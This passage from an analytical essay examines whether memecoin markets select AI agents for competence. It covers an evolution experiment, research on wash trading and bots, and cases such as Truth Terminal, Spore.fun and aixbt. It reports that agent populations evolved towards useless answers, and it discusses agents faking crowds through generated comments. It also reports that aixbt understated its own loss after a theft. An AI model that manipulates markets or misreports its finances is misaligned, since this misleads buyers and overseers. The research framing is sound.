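| Founding agents with living descendants at the end (average, out of 20) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for length, although nothing in that market penalised accuracy. Accuracy and length correlated at 0.82 across all the agents, because the model does better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral version, at 0.78, so selection did not create it. Charging for length favoured short answers, so accuracy fell along with length, much as competence falls in the invented example above.

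The neutral version shows the effect of rewriting without selection, which is the transmission term of the Price equation. Accuracy in that version rose by 29 percentage points. With ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it might still be real. If so, about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors could have come from the model's tendency to write more careful prompts. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral version, but answer length was not. In the market that charged for length, both accuracy and length ended far below their neutral levels, so selection must have overcome any such tendency.

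Selection was also most severe there. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. Even then, the average agent wrote 160 units per answer, so it was still losing money.

The prompts show how the populations adapted. In the market that fined errors, late prompts included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Where the market penalized length heavily, they included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory".

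The agents had no memory, received no feedback, and had no information about how the market paid or the possibility of bankruptcy. The model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the payment rules either, so neither it nor the agents could have planned to save money through bad answers. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), by contrast, agents revised their own instructions as they competed for contracts, and in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained models towards an audience's approval. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the population became useless at arithmetic even though an operator who inspected any single agent would have found no bad intentions.

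Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The two markets differed in whether they fined errors and in whether they charged for length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either rule. The researchers suggest trying a market that prices both accuracy and length. They chose an already known correlation and warn that others may be harder to anticipate.

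Parts of the setup resemble the situation of an agent funded by its token. Such an agent pays for its computing, so it may face pressure to write and reason less, regardless of what its audience wants. The market that charged for length also paid for answers without checking them, and buyers of a token may do the same if they plan to sell it within the hour.

But the experiment had no audience and no tradable token. The agents never communicated or traded with each other, and nobody had to guess what anyone else would pay. Its results therefore can't show whether buyers reward hype, manipulation or competence. The researchers also kept their payment rules fixed for all 25 rounds, whereas traders can lose interest in a joke within hours.

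## What raises the price of a memecoin?

If operators copy agents according to token price, an agent's prospects depend on what makes people buy a token. The research on this covers memecoins in general. Some of the coins may have had agents behind them, but the researchers didn't count those separately, so their results describe the market an agent would enter, not agents in particular.

### How few succeed

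The usual measure of early success on Pump.fun is graduation, which takes about 85 SOL of net buying. Mancino (2025), in *The Memecoin Phenomenon*, found that in the last three months of 2024, fewer than 2% of new tokens graduated even on the best day. Marino and colleagues counted 4,338 graduates among 655,770 launches in September 2025, a rate of about 0.66%.

The figures for 2026 are less certain. Kamat (2026), in *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun*, reports 1,597 graduates among 749,816 tokens from May and June, or 0.21%. This is a minimum, because the data-gathering software checked a list of the 50 newest tokens once a minute and could miss tokens that graduated after dropping off it. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 200,443 launches and 5,862 graduations over 88 hours in late September. The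 ratio is 2.9%, but the true graduation rate was probably lower. Only 2.4% of the fully recorded launches ever held even 60 SOL, so some of the graduates must have launched before the recording began or have incomplete records. More than half of the fully recorded launches never held more than 1 SOL.

Most coins that reach price-tracking sites also do badly. Mongardini and Mei followed 20,327 coins from these sites, which leave out many of the complete failures, for three months from October 2024. About a third fell in price, and another third did not trade at all. The rest rose by a median of 21%, and 707 coins (3.5% of the total) more than doubled.

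Many tokens end in a "rug pull", in which insiders sell their holdings or withdraw the money behind a token, then abandon it. *From Hype to Collapse* (2026) examined 100,063 tokens that were new to three Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025 and classified 76,469 as rug pulls. *Catching the Rug* (Li, Nott-Whaley and Kuznetsov, 2026) looked at 6.4 million Solana tokens over seven months and found that the vast majority showed features of a rug pull within an hour of launch. These classifications are based on trading patterns, which can't establish what the insiders intended.

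### Manipulation among the winners

Mongardini and Mei examined the 707 coins that had more than doubled in price and found signs of manipulation in 584 of them, or 82.6%. The evidence was weaker for 273 of these coins, where the only sign was a warning feature, most often that ten wallets held more than 30% of the supply. The other 311, or 44% of the 707, showed wash trading or price inflation through a thin liquidity pool.

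To find wash trading, Mongardini and Mei looked for days when a coin's trading volume rose by more than 500% while its price moved by less than 5%. They then checked whether the same wallets had been on both sides of the trades, for example by buying and selling almost equal amounts. They found 1,014 cases in 282 coins. A single trader was responsible for half of them, and the median case involved only $830 of trading.

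Wash trading barely moves the price directly, so it can raise the price only by attracting other buyers. DexScreener, a site that traders use to find tokens, ranks them by trading volume. CoinGecko and CoinMarketCap, the best-known tracking sites, expect a minimum volume before they list a coin. A few hundred dollars of fake trading can therefore put a coin in front of new buyers.

A trader can inflate a memecoin's price without any other buyers if the coin's liquidity pool is thin. Mongardini and Mei found 72 cases of this in 40 coins. The median purchase was $54, and in half of the cases the price rose by more than 500%. The targets were mostly old, neglected coins, with a median age of 209 days. In the wider sample, 47 coins had market capitalisations above $1 billion, and more than half of those had less than $1,000 in their pools. One had a market capitalisation of $151 billion and almost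 no money in its pool.

The 82.6% figure does not prove that manipulation caused the gains, because Mongardini and Mei did not run the same tests on the coins that failed to double. Ten wallets may well hold most of the supply of many worthless coins too. Mongardini and Mei also report that 62.9% of the high performers that later went through a pump and dump or a rug pull had earlier shown wash trading or pool inflation. This is weaker evidence of a sequence than it seems, because 44% of all the high performers had shown one or the other.

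### Bots that fake interest and bots that buy early

Luo and colleagues studied 6,000 Pump.fun coins, using their full trading records and the comments on the site. They looked for four kinds of bot, meaning wallets controlled by a script.

| Bot | What it does | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle bot | Buys for the coin's creator through wallets that seem unconnected | A wallet other than the creator's buys in the same block as the launch |
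| Sniper bot | Buys a stranger's new coin before people can react | A purchase within the next five blocks, or about two seconds |
| Bump bot | Buys and sells the same amount over and over | Many matching pairs of trades with almost no change in holdings |
| Comment bot | Posts excited comments to simulate a community | A language model judges more than one comment to be a bot's |

Bump bots exploit the site's design, in which every trade sends the coin's name to the front page, where it jiggles briefly. Comment bots tend to post slogans without context, such as "Bro moon incoming right now".

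Coins with bump bots or comment bots reached higher peak prices than coins without them, and their pools took longer to drain after the peak. The two kinds of bot that buy early made little difference to either measure. Coins with bundle bots, about a quarter of the sample, had slightly lower peaks and collapsed faster. Luo and colleagues conclude that bots that buy early mainly move profit from slower traders to faster ones.

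Fake interest may be linked to high prices because the bots attracted buyers, because their operators chose coins that were already rising, or because creators who pay for bots also spend money on other promotion. The detection method can also mistake real people for bots, since enthusiastic people write slogans too. A coin that stays popular for longer collects more comments, so it is more likely to get two that look like a bot's.

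In Gafarov's data, tokens that attracted wallets from known trading groups rose and fell more sharply than tokens that didn't. The difference disappeared when Gafarov compared them only with similar tokens, so comparisons between dissimilar tokens can mislead.

Early buying through hidden wallets seems to be common, though estimates depend on the definition. Pine Analytics' *Exit Liquidity Machines* traced sniper wallets funded by a coin's own creator. According to Manning (2025), in *How Solana Meme Coin Snipers on Pump.fun Manipulate Markets*, this affected more than 15,000 launches, or up to 1.75% of the total, and the snipers succeeded 87% of the time. Gafarov used a broader definition, counting every case in which one wallet funded at least three others that then bought the same token, and found about 100,000 cases in 88 hours. In 40% of them, several of the funded wallets later sent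 money to a single destination, which suggests that apparently separate buyers were often the same buyer.

### What the first minutes predict

Half of the tokens that graduated in September 2025 did so within 4.4 minutes. Marino and colleagues therefore looked for signals that a trader could see while a token was still on the bonding curve. The simplest is the size of the token's SOL reserve, which starts at 30. About 10% of tokens whose reserve reached 50 SOL went on to graduate, compared with 35% of those that reached 80 SOL.

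The number of trades was the best additional signal. Tokens that reached a given reserve within a few dozen trades graduated far more often than tokens that needed hundreds. Marino and colleagues suggest that money arriving quickly reflects conviction and a community that forms quickly. The money could equally come from one rich buyer, possibly the creator, who has already decided to make the token graduate. The pattern held when Marino and colleagues excluded tokens with fewer than ten trades, but an operator with several wallets can easily make ten trades.

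A token's chance of graduating also varied with who traded it. Marino and colleagues treated a trade as bot-like if it went straight to the blockchain program instead of through Pump.fun's website. Among tokens that reached 80 SOL, the graduation rate was 44% if at least 30% of trades came through the website, compared with 35% overall. The presence of traders who had made large profits earlier in the month was a weaker sign of graduation, perhaps because they help a token rise and then sell quickly.

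Gafarov's results fit with this if we treat a good start and graduation as separate outcomes. Among tokens that held less than 20 SOL after their first minute, 1.8% reached that level later. Gafarov ranked these tokens by how many of their first buyers belonged to a large network of wallets that had repeatedly bought the same coins. Of the top 500, 29% later reached 20 SOL. The ranking seems mostly to measure how crowded the first minute was, and more careful methods of identifying coordinated groups were worse predictors. A crowd of fast, habitual traders may therefore be a good sign for the next few minutes, even if they don't stay long enough for the token to graduate.

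These signals are all correlations, and several show little more than that a token with many buyers is likely to get more. Buyers also have very little time to judge quality. They can't test a piece of software in four minutes, although some may have known an agent's work before its token existed.

### Who makes the money

Creators have a reason to sell before graduation. The 30 SOL that exist only in the pricing formula limit how far a large sale lowers the price, and they disappear at graduation. Someone who had spent the first 10 SOL on a token would get about 56 SOL by selling everything just before graduation, compared with about 48 SOL just after. Marino and colleagues found at least one sudden price drop before graduation in 92% of the 184,282 tokens with at least 30 trades. Their rule flags any fall far outside a token's normal range, so it also catches some large but innocent sales.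 In *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun*, Gafarov (2026) studied repeated collapses in which insiders sold, and found that the seller was usually a single creator wallet.

The same study simulates a team that launches a token, buys early through 30 wallets and sells everything once the token has attracted enough money. The team made money in all 10,000 runs of the basic version, with an average profit of 29.6 SOL, while the other traders together lost an average of 39.8 SOL. A profit was almost guaranteed because new buyers keep arriving in this version whatever the team does. When Gafarov let the amount of attention vary from token to token, the team's result depended mainly on that attention, on fees and on how much the team traded. Constant trading among the team's own wallets was costly, and reacting to the arrival of other traders added little. In the real data, groups' recorded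 cash flows were positive in most periods, but trading costs of about 2% on each purchase and sale could turn positive results negative.

Gafarov's study of early buyers simulated an outsider who follows insiders by buying a new token as soon as a known group of them buys it. This trader lost money in all 32 versions of the strategy and did no better than someone who bought at random moments.

Gafarov (2026), in *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins*, gave the follower much better information. The study covers ten periods between April 2024 and September 2026, eight of which contained at least one team with a strong record. Gafarov chose the teams and the best selling points in hindsight. A follower who started each period with 1 SOL ended with 1.10 to 11.32 SOL on paper, but in three of the eight periods less than 1 SOL of this was cash and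 the rest was in tokens that had never reached the selling point. Nine of the 19 teams became recognisable only after their last launch, when it was too late to follow them. Accounts that followed the other ten ended above 1 SOL, but the method still used some information about the teams' wallets that a real trader would not yet have had.

Luo and colleagues used three agents based on GPT-4o to judge the coin, the trader to copy and the timing. In a test on past trades, copying the chosen traders returned an average of 3% per coin after costs, while the traders themselves, who always bought first, earned 14%. Copying traders chosen by conventional statistical models lost money.

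An outsider with good information can perhaps make a small profit, but most people who buy late lose money. According to economic research cited by Gafarov, people still take part in pump-and-dump schemes because they are overconfident and like to gamble. A token that depends on such people needs a steady supply of new buyers, which favours creators who can reach people who haven't yet lost money.

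### Fame, themes and products

The evidence on other causes of success is much weaker. Luo and colleagues list celebrity endorsements among the drivers of memecoin prices and note that the launch of the TRUMP coin in January 2025 drew in millions of traders. They did not test the effect of endorsements, and one famous success is weak evidence about the typical endorsed coin. DePaul University's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Rug Pulls* describes creators who use influencers and Telegram groups to build excitement before they sell. Mancino recounts that Pump.fun suspended its livestreams in late 2024 because some creators were performing extreme stunts to promote their coins. The creators in these accounts believed such tactics would work, but they may have been wrong.

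In Mongardini and Mei's list of established memecoins, 7.2% of names contained "dog", 6.9% "cat" and 5.0% "AI". These figures show which themes creators imitate, but not whether a theme raises a coin's price. If a thousand people launch dog coins because Dogecoin succeeded, nearly all of those coins can still fail.

Newness may matter more. Coins created in the first weeks of October 2024, just before Mongardini and Mei collected their data, had a median market capitalisation of about $215,000 on Solana and $883,000 on Base, compared with $4,100 for all coins in the study. Buyers may prefer new coins, but the tracking sites may also pick up new coins mainly when they are active, and old coins have had more time to collapse.

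Kamat tested whether graduation could be predicted from facts available at launch, including whether a token had a website, a Twitter account or a Telegram group, its initial market capitalisation, and how many other tokens had launched in the previous five minutes. Kamat fitted a model to 15 days of launches and applied it unchanged to the next 14. Its accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The market may have changed within two weeks, or the errors in the graduation records may have changed. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that a website or a social media account reliably helps.

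Whether a working product raises a memecoin's price remains untested. Marino and colleagues deliberately left project quality out of their analysis, and most of the tokens they studied had no serious project behind them. A useful agent might well attract buyers, but these data can't show whether it would attract more than an amusing one would.

### What an agent would need

An agent with enough money can push a memecoin to a low enough price target just by buying it. Gafarov ranked tokens by how much the creator bought at launch, and the top 500 all reached 20 SOL, mainly because the creator's purchase took them there at once. The ranking was much less useful for predicting what other people would do. Among tokens still below 20 SOL after a minute, only 5.8% of the 500 with the largest creator purchases got there later.

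If operators copied every agent whose token had reached 20 SOL, they would favour agents that have money and spend it on their own tokens. Such purchases are trade-based manipulation, and they can raise an agent's fitness without persuading anyone. Copies could also inherit the advantage if a successful agent pays for their first purchases.

A memecoin's price lasts only if other people put money in. The most useful trait for this is probably the ability to gather a crowd within minutes, which suits hype better than careful argument and gives a large advantage to an agent that already has followers. Faking a crowd may help too, if the association Luo and colleagues found is at least partly causal. A bump bot pays a fee on every trade, but a language model agent can write a hundred fake comments for almost nothing and make them refer to one another so that they look less like a bot's.

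Whether the agent should then sell depends on what its operator rewards. Selling before graduation brings in more cash but lowers the price. Copying the most profitable agents would therefore favour quick sellers, while copying the agents with the highest token prices would favour those that hold.

For any of these traits to spread, success also has to be repeatable. Marino and colleagues identified the 100 creators with the best graduation rates in the first half of September 2025, among those who had launched at least 50 tokens. In the second half of the month, 0.5% of these creators' new tokens graduated, compared with 0.6% of all tokens over the whole month. Their earlier success may have been mostly luck, although creators who launch 50 tokens in two weeks are unlikely to be the most careful. Gafarov found more consistency among a few large pools of fast wallets. Tokens that these wallets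 bought were two to four times as likely to reach 20 SOL, even when compared with other tokens from the same creator, but no more likely to graduate. The most repeatable skill in these data is therefore buying tokens that start well, though the wallets may be partly choosing such tokens and partly pushing up their prices.

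## What happened to AI agents that lived on their own tokens?

Most of the agents with well-documented tokens became famous during one boom, which began in October 2024 and peaked in January 2025. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. Evidence about individual agents comes mainly from press interviews and two academic papers, and it over-represents agents that attracted unusual attention.

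### Truth Terminal

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a web designer in New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus talking to each other and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one, the models invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene image that spread online in the early 2000s. Ayrey then tried to train a model to talk like himself. He told Pirate Wires that a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when he had provoked Claude into refusing a request. The resulting model talked like a crude, attention-seeking teenager and kept returning to the goatse religion.

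This model, Truth Terminal, began posting on X in June 2024. Ayrey had not planned its personality or designed it to sell anything. Its first large sum came from a fan, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin in July after it posted that it wanted its own processor and "financial security". DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes him as calling the money an unconditional research grant to the bot and Ayrey.

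Truth Terminal had also suggested launching a token that only users who interacted with it enough could buy. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI agent funded by Marc Andreessen adopts its own memecoin*, the prospect of this token led users to start "farming" interactions with Truth Terminal, though this gradually died down.

The token that made Truth Terminal famous came from someone else. *Truth Terminal*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong, gives the sequence of events. At 10:11 p.m. on 10 October, the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, a crypto enthusiast linked a new token to the bot, with almost the same name as the species and GOAT for short. At 1:16 a.m. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and twelve minutes later it did. The Information describes the endorsement as unprompted, which seems inconsistent with Ayrey's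 question.

Hu and Rong write that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself, but Ayrey denied this on X, saying someone else had made the token and tagged the bot. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* also reports that neither Ayrey nor the bot created it, and *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to an anonymous Pump.fun user. Endorsing a stranger's token takes much less initiative than inventing, launching and marketing one.

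A false story about GOAT's origin may have helped raise its price. On 15 October, an X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote that Andreessen had funded an AI agent that had "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean that the bot had created its own coin. DL News reports that GOAT doubled in value by the end of the day as they spread the claim. If the rumour did push up the price, the token benefited from a false claim that the agent itself hadn't made. GOAT passed $300 million that week and eventually peaked at $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires.

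Truth Terminal's personality can't fully explain GOAT's success, because the same bot inspired fans and scammers to create thousands of other tokens. They constantly tagged the bot and sent it free tokens, hoping for a mention. Fartcoin, one of the tokens it inspired, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025, well above GOAT's peak, while most of the others presumably failed. The bot's endorsement probably had some effect. On 21 October it briefly endorsed a token called Russell, which rose 30% within hours.

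The attention also affected what Truth Terminal posted. It once tweeted about a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey, its operator, eventually added a filter that reduced its dealings with crypto, even though the market had rewarded it for talking about tokens. An operator who mainly wanted money would probably have made it talk about them more.

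Ayrey also strongly influenced what readers saw. He told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he chose among different branches of the model's output and steered it towards novelty. He controlled the account and had set up the bot's Bitcoin wallet. An unknown part of the bot's appeal therefore came from a human editor with a good sense of what would amuse people, and a copy of the model would have lacked his editing.

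Truth Terminal had many imitators. Hu and Rong describe ElizaOS, a free software kit for making agents, as an attempt to build on Truth Terminal's success. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024) introduces Zerebro, an agent designed to spread memes that come true because people act on them, and cites GOAT as evidence that such memes can move money. Imitators could copy the strange memes, the X account and the token, but not the gift from a famous investor or the novelty of being first.

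### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which provides secure computing for AI agents, wanted agents that needed no human operator. They launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 under the rule "AI must be created only by AI". Each agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that hides a program and its passwords even from the machine's owner. Each agent launched a token on Pump.fun, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to rent computing power.

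An agent reproduced when its valuation crossed $500,000, so a brief peak was apparently enough. If an agent missed this target and shut down, its remaining money went into a common fund. The program could randomly change a child's settings, including its posting frequency, its prompt style, and the levels at which it managed its token's liquidity.

Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, traced the agents' tokens and transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the developers for an hour each. All but 946 of the posts were replies to other accounts, so the agent's public work was almost entirely conversation. Hu and Rong didn't test whether any kind of post raised the token's price.

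The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations:

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (Adam and Eve) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A population shrinks when its members leave fewer than one child each, as happened from the third generation on.

#### Snipers and trolls

The first threat came from snipers, who could see each child's launch coming because the wallets that paid for it were public. They could then buy the token's initial supply in the same block as the launch. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1". Since the original agent survived, they presumably mean its first attempts to launch children.

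The developers hurriedly wrote a patch that spread an agent's money over seven launches and kept the token least affected by snipers. Legitimate users complained that this was a "pre-announced rug", presumably because anyone who bought one of the other six was left with an abandoned token. In the next version, the agent launched candidate tokens in random phases, dropped any with suspicious early buying, and published a token's address only once the buying looked natural.

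People wrote both defences, though Hu and Rong call this an evolutionary arms race. The third generation was better protected than the second because the developers had learned from their mistakes. No agent found a better way to launch and passed it on to its offspring. The change would count as the result of selection among agents only if it had happened without the developers' help.

The agents' memories were another weakness. One agent stored every mention and reply it received, and these influenced its later posts. Trolls found that the agent would start repeating an insult if they sent it often enough. Truth Terminal had a similar problem with people who wanted it to promote their tokens. Both agents needed to talk to strangers to attract buyers, and this let strangers influence what the agents posted.

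#### Adam and Eve

The original agent's first two children, Adam and Eve, had identical settings but soon posted very differently. When a developer suggested letting the community add "DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its lineage, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the memories each agent had formed during two weeks of different conversations.

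That is plausible, but a language model's output is also partly random. Adam might have given Eve's answer if the developer had asked again. Hu and Rong acknowledge that nobody could reproduce the split exactly, and one pair of agents isn't enough to separate the effect of memory from chance.

Tong, a human, then turned the two posted answers into rules that each agent's descendants would inherit. Adam's descendants would launch quickly with no protection from snipers, and he expected most to die and a few to do spectacularly well. Eve's would accept proposals from the community, limit how much each person could contribute, and set aside money for liquidity and running costs. Hu and Rong don't report which line did better.

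#### Hype and intelligence

Phala advertises Spore.fun as AI evolution toward artificial general intelligence, and says that mutation and selection produce diversity and resilience "surpassing human-designed systems". The design gave selection little chance to achieve either, because all the agents ran on the same language model and a successful agent couldn't pass on a better one. A new prompt might make an agent more careful or entertaining, but posting more or less often would hardly make it more intelligent.

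Hu and Rong conclude that hype was a stronger, though more volatile, influence on fitness than any trait in the agents' original design. By hype they mean excitement among traders and on social media, not a trait of the agents' own posts. Their conclusion suggests that differences between agents may have mattered little compared with the mood of the market. It doesn't show that agents that hyped their tokens more had more children.

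One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that large sums flowed into the tokens of the agents Adam and Eve almost immediately after launch. Buyers had seen almost nothing of what either agent could do. They were probably betting on the parent's fame and the idea of AI agents having children.

By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still alive. Its token had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* shows that by late November 2026, the token's market capitalisation had fallen to about $61,600, which was 99.92% below its peak of about $81 million on 1 January 2025, a week after Spore.fun's launch. More than 18,000 wallets still held the token, but only about seven cents' worth had been traded in the previous 24 hours. These figures don't show whether the agent was still running.

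#### How much of this was selection?

Spore.fun nominally met all three of Lewontin's conditions for selection, but it is unknown whether the inherited settings affected token prices. Hu and Rong don't compare the settings of successful and unsuccessful agents, and with only 13 descendants, a few lucky launches could have produced the whole pattern.

The timing of the launches makes the pattern even harder to interpret. The first children launched when agent token prices were near their peak, while later ones had to find buyers during what Hu and Rong call a "meme-coin winter". The developers also changed the launch procedure between generations. If the fourth generation did worse than the second, the cause could be the market, the new procedure or the random changes to the children's settings.

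Spore.fun also had no control group like the neutral version of Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. A comparable test would have given some agents children regardless of what their tokens were worth. Running many pairs of identical agents at the same time would have shown how much of the difference in token prices was due to luck.

The founder outlived all its descendants, so the population lost any improvements they had made. But Spore.fun showed that an agent's token can pay for its computing, and that a program can use the token's price to decide when to copy the agent, without a person approving each copy.

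The agents were less independent than the founding rule suggests. The developers could shut down any agent with a switch. X capped each account at 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from developer accounts, and could suspend bots it considered manipulative. A suspended agent could lose its audience no matter how well its token was doing, so there was at least some pressure against the most blatant manipulation.

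### Agents that offered to invest

Outsiders can partly check the results of an agent that invests money. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined the public wallets of agents that claimed to invest. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, an investment firm, but the findings are unflattering to the industry.

The largest of these agents was ai16z, named as a play on Andreessen's firm, a16z. It was the ElizaOS project's flagship trading agent, and it funded its trading with a token whose market capitalisation peaked at $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025. Other agents came from Virtuals Protocol, a launch site where people had created more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. The table compares the peak market capitalisation of six agents' tokens with the most money each agent managed. The two peaks usually fell on different days, so the ratios are only rough.

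| Agent | Peak value of token | Peak money managed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | $2.7 billion | $23 million | 118 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275 million | $172,000 | 1,600 |
| Vader AI | $143 million | $27,500 | 5,200 |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,200 | 10,100 |
| TOPKEK | $2.3 million | $1.4 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | 1.0 |

Axelrod's token was once worth about ten times as much as TOPKEK's ever was, although Axelrod never managed more than about $2,200. Yu and colleagues list ten such agents, and the correlation between their rankings by token value and by money managed is only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. By comparison, the tokens of established services such as Aave and Uniswap are worth less than the money those services hold.

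A skilled manager can have a small fund, so the amount managed is a poor measure of skill. Hype also affects it. One of ai16z's largest holdings was its own token, and most of the agents' portfolios were mainly small, volatile tokens whose prices rose in the same boom. For nearly all the agents, the amount managed peaked days or weeks after the token did. This suggests that excitement about an agent brought money into its fund, and gives little support to the idea that a good investment record attracted buyers first.

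A better test is whether the people who held an agent's token did well when the agent's investments did. Yu and colleagues estimated the profits and losses of 11 agents on Solana and of the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. They found no reliable link:

- ai16z had large gains on its investments, but its holders made a small loss overall.
- Aiccelerate DAO also had gains, while its holders lost an average of $16,614 per wallet.
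- Truth Terminal's investments lost money, but GOAT's holders made $24.1 million between them.
- Zerebro and its holders both came out ahead.

Truth Terminal and Zerebro, both known for memes, were the only agents whose holders had gained overall by the end of February 2026. The method counts free tokens as purchases, and Truth Terminal's admirers gave away many tokens, so these gains are weak evidence that entertainment served buyers better than investing did. Even among GOAT's holders, only 36% made a profit.

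Across all 11 agents, holders lost $191.7 million, and about 62% of wallets lost money. The top 1% of profitable wallets took 81% of all gains.

It is also unclear how much of the investing the agents did themselves. A blockchain shows which wallet made a trade, but not whether a program or a person decided on it. ElizaOS developers told Yu and colleagues that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said few agents on its site were advanced. Some token holders may have thought they were backing an AI investor when a person was making the trades.

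Members of the Virtuals team also attributed agents' success to founders who used their real names and knew a lot about trading. They may be right, although Yu and colleagues don't test this or say how the team judged success. If they are right, competence did help, but it was partly the founder's competence. Someone who copied the agent's prompt would not get the founder's reputation or most of the founder's knowledge.

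#### A market commentator

The agent aixbt comes closest to a test of useful output, because its work was public. It read social media and market data and posted about which crypto tokens looked promising. Around January 2025, BeInCrypto reported that aixbt had promoted 416 tokens, with an average return of 19%. Only 48% had risen, so a minority of large winners must have produced most of the return.

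This record is weak evidence about aixbt's skill. Prices were rising quickly at the time, so the gains should be compared with those of similar tokens that aixbt hadn't mentioned. Its posts may also have caused some of the gains, since hundreds of thousands of wallets held its token and many of their owners probably followed its advice. A follower who bought immediately would profit, at least for a while, whether aixbt had predicted the gains or caused them.

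Aixbt's own token peaked on 16 January 2025 at a total value of about $950 million. Alea Research's *Signal Is All You Need* noted soon afterwards that the token was falling even though aixbt led a ranking of crypto influencers by attention. Until then, attention and favourable comment had usually come before price rises. By 2026 the token had lost about 98% of its peak value, according to CoinMarketCap's *aixbt price*.

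In March 2025, a thief took about $100,000 in cryptocurrency from aixbt. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the attacker had gained access to the dashboard that controlled the agent. aixbt said that someone had "baited" it into sending the money. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* notes that aixbt's developer denied this, and that the agent also seemed to understate the loss. People who relied on aixbt for market news would have got a poor account of the agent's own finances.

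### The shared boom and later agents

These agents did very different things, but most of their tokens peaked within three weeks of each other. Yu and colleagues list peak dates for ten agents' tokens, seven of which peaked between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. Spore.fun's token peaked in the same period, and aixbt's peaked just after it. Agent tokens then fell an average of 93%, while SOL, Solana's currency, fell 54% from its high.

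When tokens rise and fall together this much, it is hard to tell from price which agents are worth copying. An agent launched in December 2024 had a far better chance of success than the same agent launched the following March. Someone who later compared the two might credit the first agent's jokes or cheerful tone, when the main difference was the launch date. Selection could still have favored some traits among agents launched in the same week, but no one seems to have published a comparison of such agents.

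Software for making more agents spread more widely than anything else after Truth Terminal. ElizaOS ran both ai16z and every agent on Spore.fun, and it worked with any personality. Its spread shows that developers copied a convenient way to launch agents, but it isn't evidence that buyers preferred one kind of agent to another.

There seems to be no comparable record of an agent launched in 2026 that had to pay for its own computing with a token. The tools to build one exist, and an agent quoted in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* hoped to pay its own server bills, which suggests that the idea still appeals to agents, and perhaps to the people who run them. All the agents described here began on models from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models are much more capable, so an agent built on one might be better at trading, spotting trolls and persuading people to buy.

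## Does copying by an audience favour skilled advisers?

The agents of the 2024–25 boom left records too short to judge whether their audiences chose well. Human financial influencers have given public advice for more than a decade, and researchers can compare that advice with later price changes. If audiences reliably identify skilled human advisers, they might also identify competent agents, and a token's price would then be some evidence of its agent's competence.

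### Why people copy the successful

Someone who wants to learn to hunt can try every method alone, which takes years, or copy a good hunter. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The Evolution of Prestige*, argued that natural selection favoured people who could rank others by success and copy the best. Good hunters have little reason to teach for nothing, so learners defer to them, flattering them and doing them favours to stay close enough to watch. A newcomer who has not seen anybody hunt can then save more effort by choosing to copy the hunter everyone else defers to.

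People who copy successful advisers end up copying skilled ones when skill strongly affects results and there are enough results to judge by. Suppose one hunter brings home meat on 60% of days and another on 40%. Over five days, the worse hunter does at least as well as the better one more than a third of the time. Over a hundred days, this happens about once in 400 comparisons. A village that has watched both hunters for years will rarely pick the wrong one, but a trader who has seen two agents make five predictions each could easily pick the worse agent.

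Another weakness of copying whoever is admired is that admirers who copied other admirers add no new evidence. An account with 10,000 followers might have impressed 10,000 people separately, or it might have impressed 100, with the other 9,900 following because it looked popular. Accounts can also buy fake followers, which would be harder for a hunter to do in a village.

### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether a hit would become a hit again if history were rerun. Their study, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, used a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the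 same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

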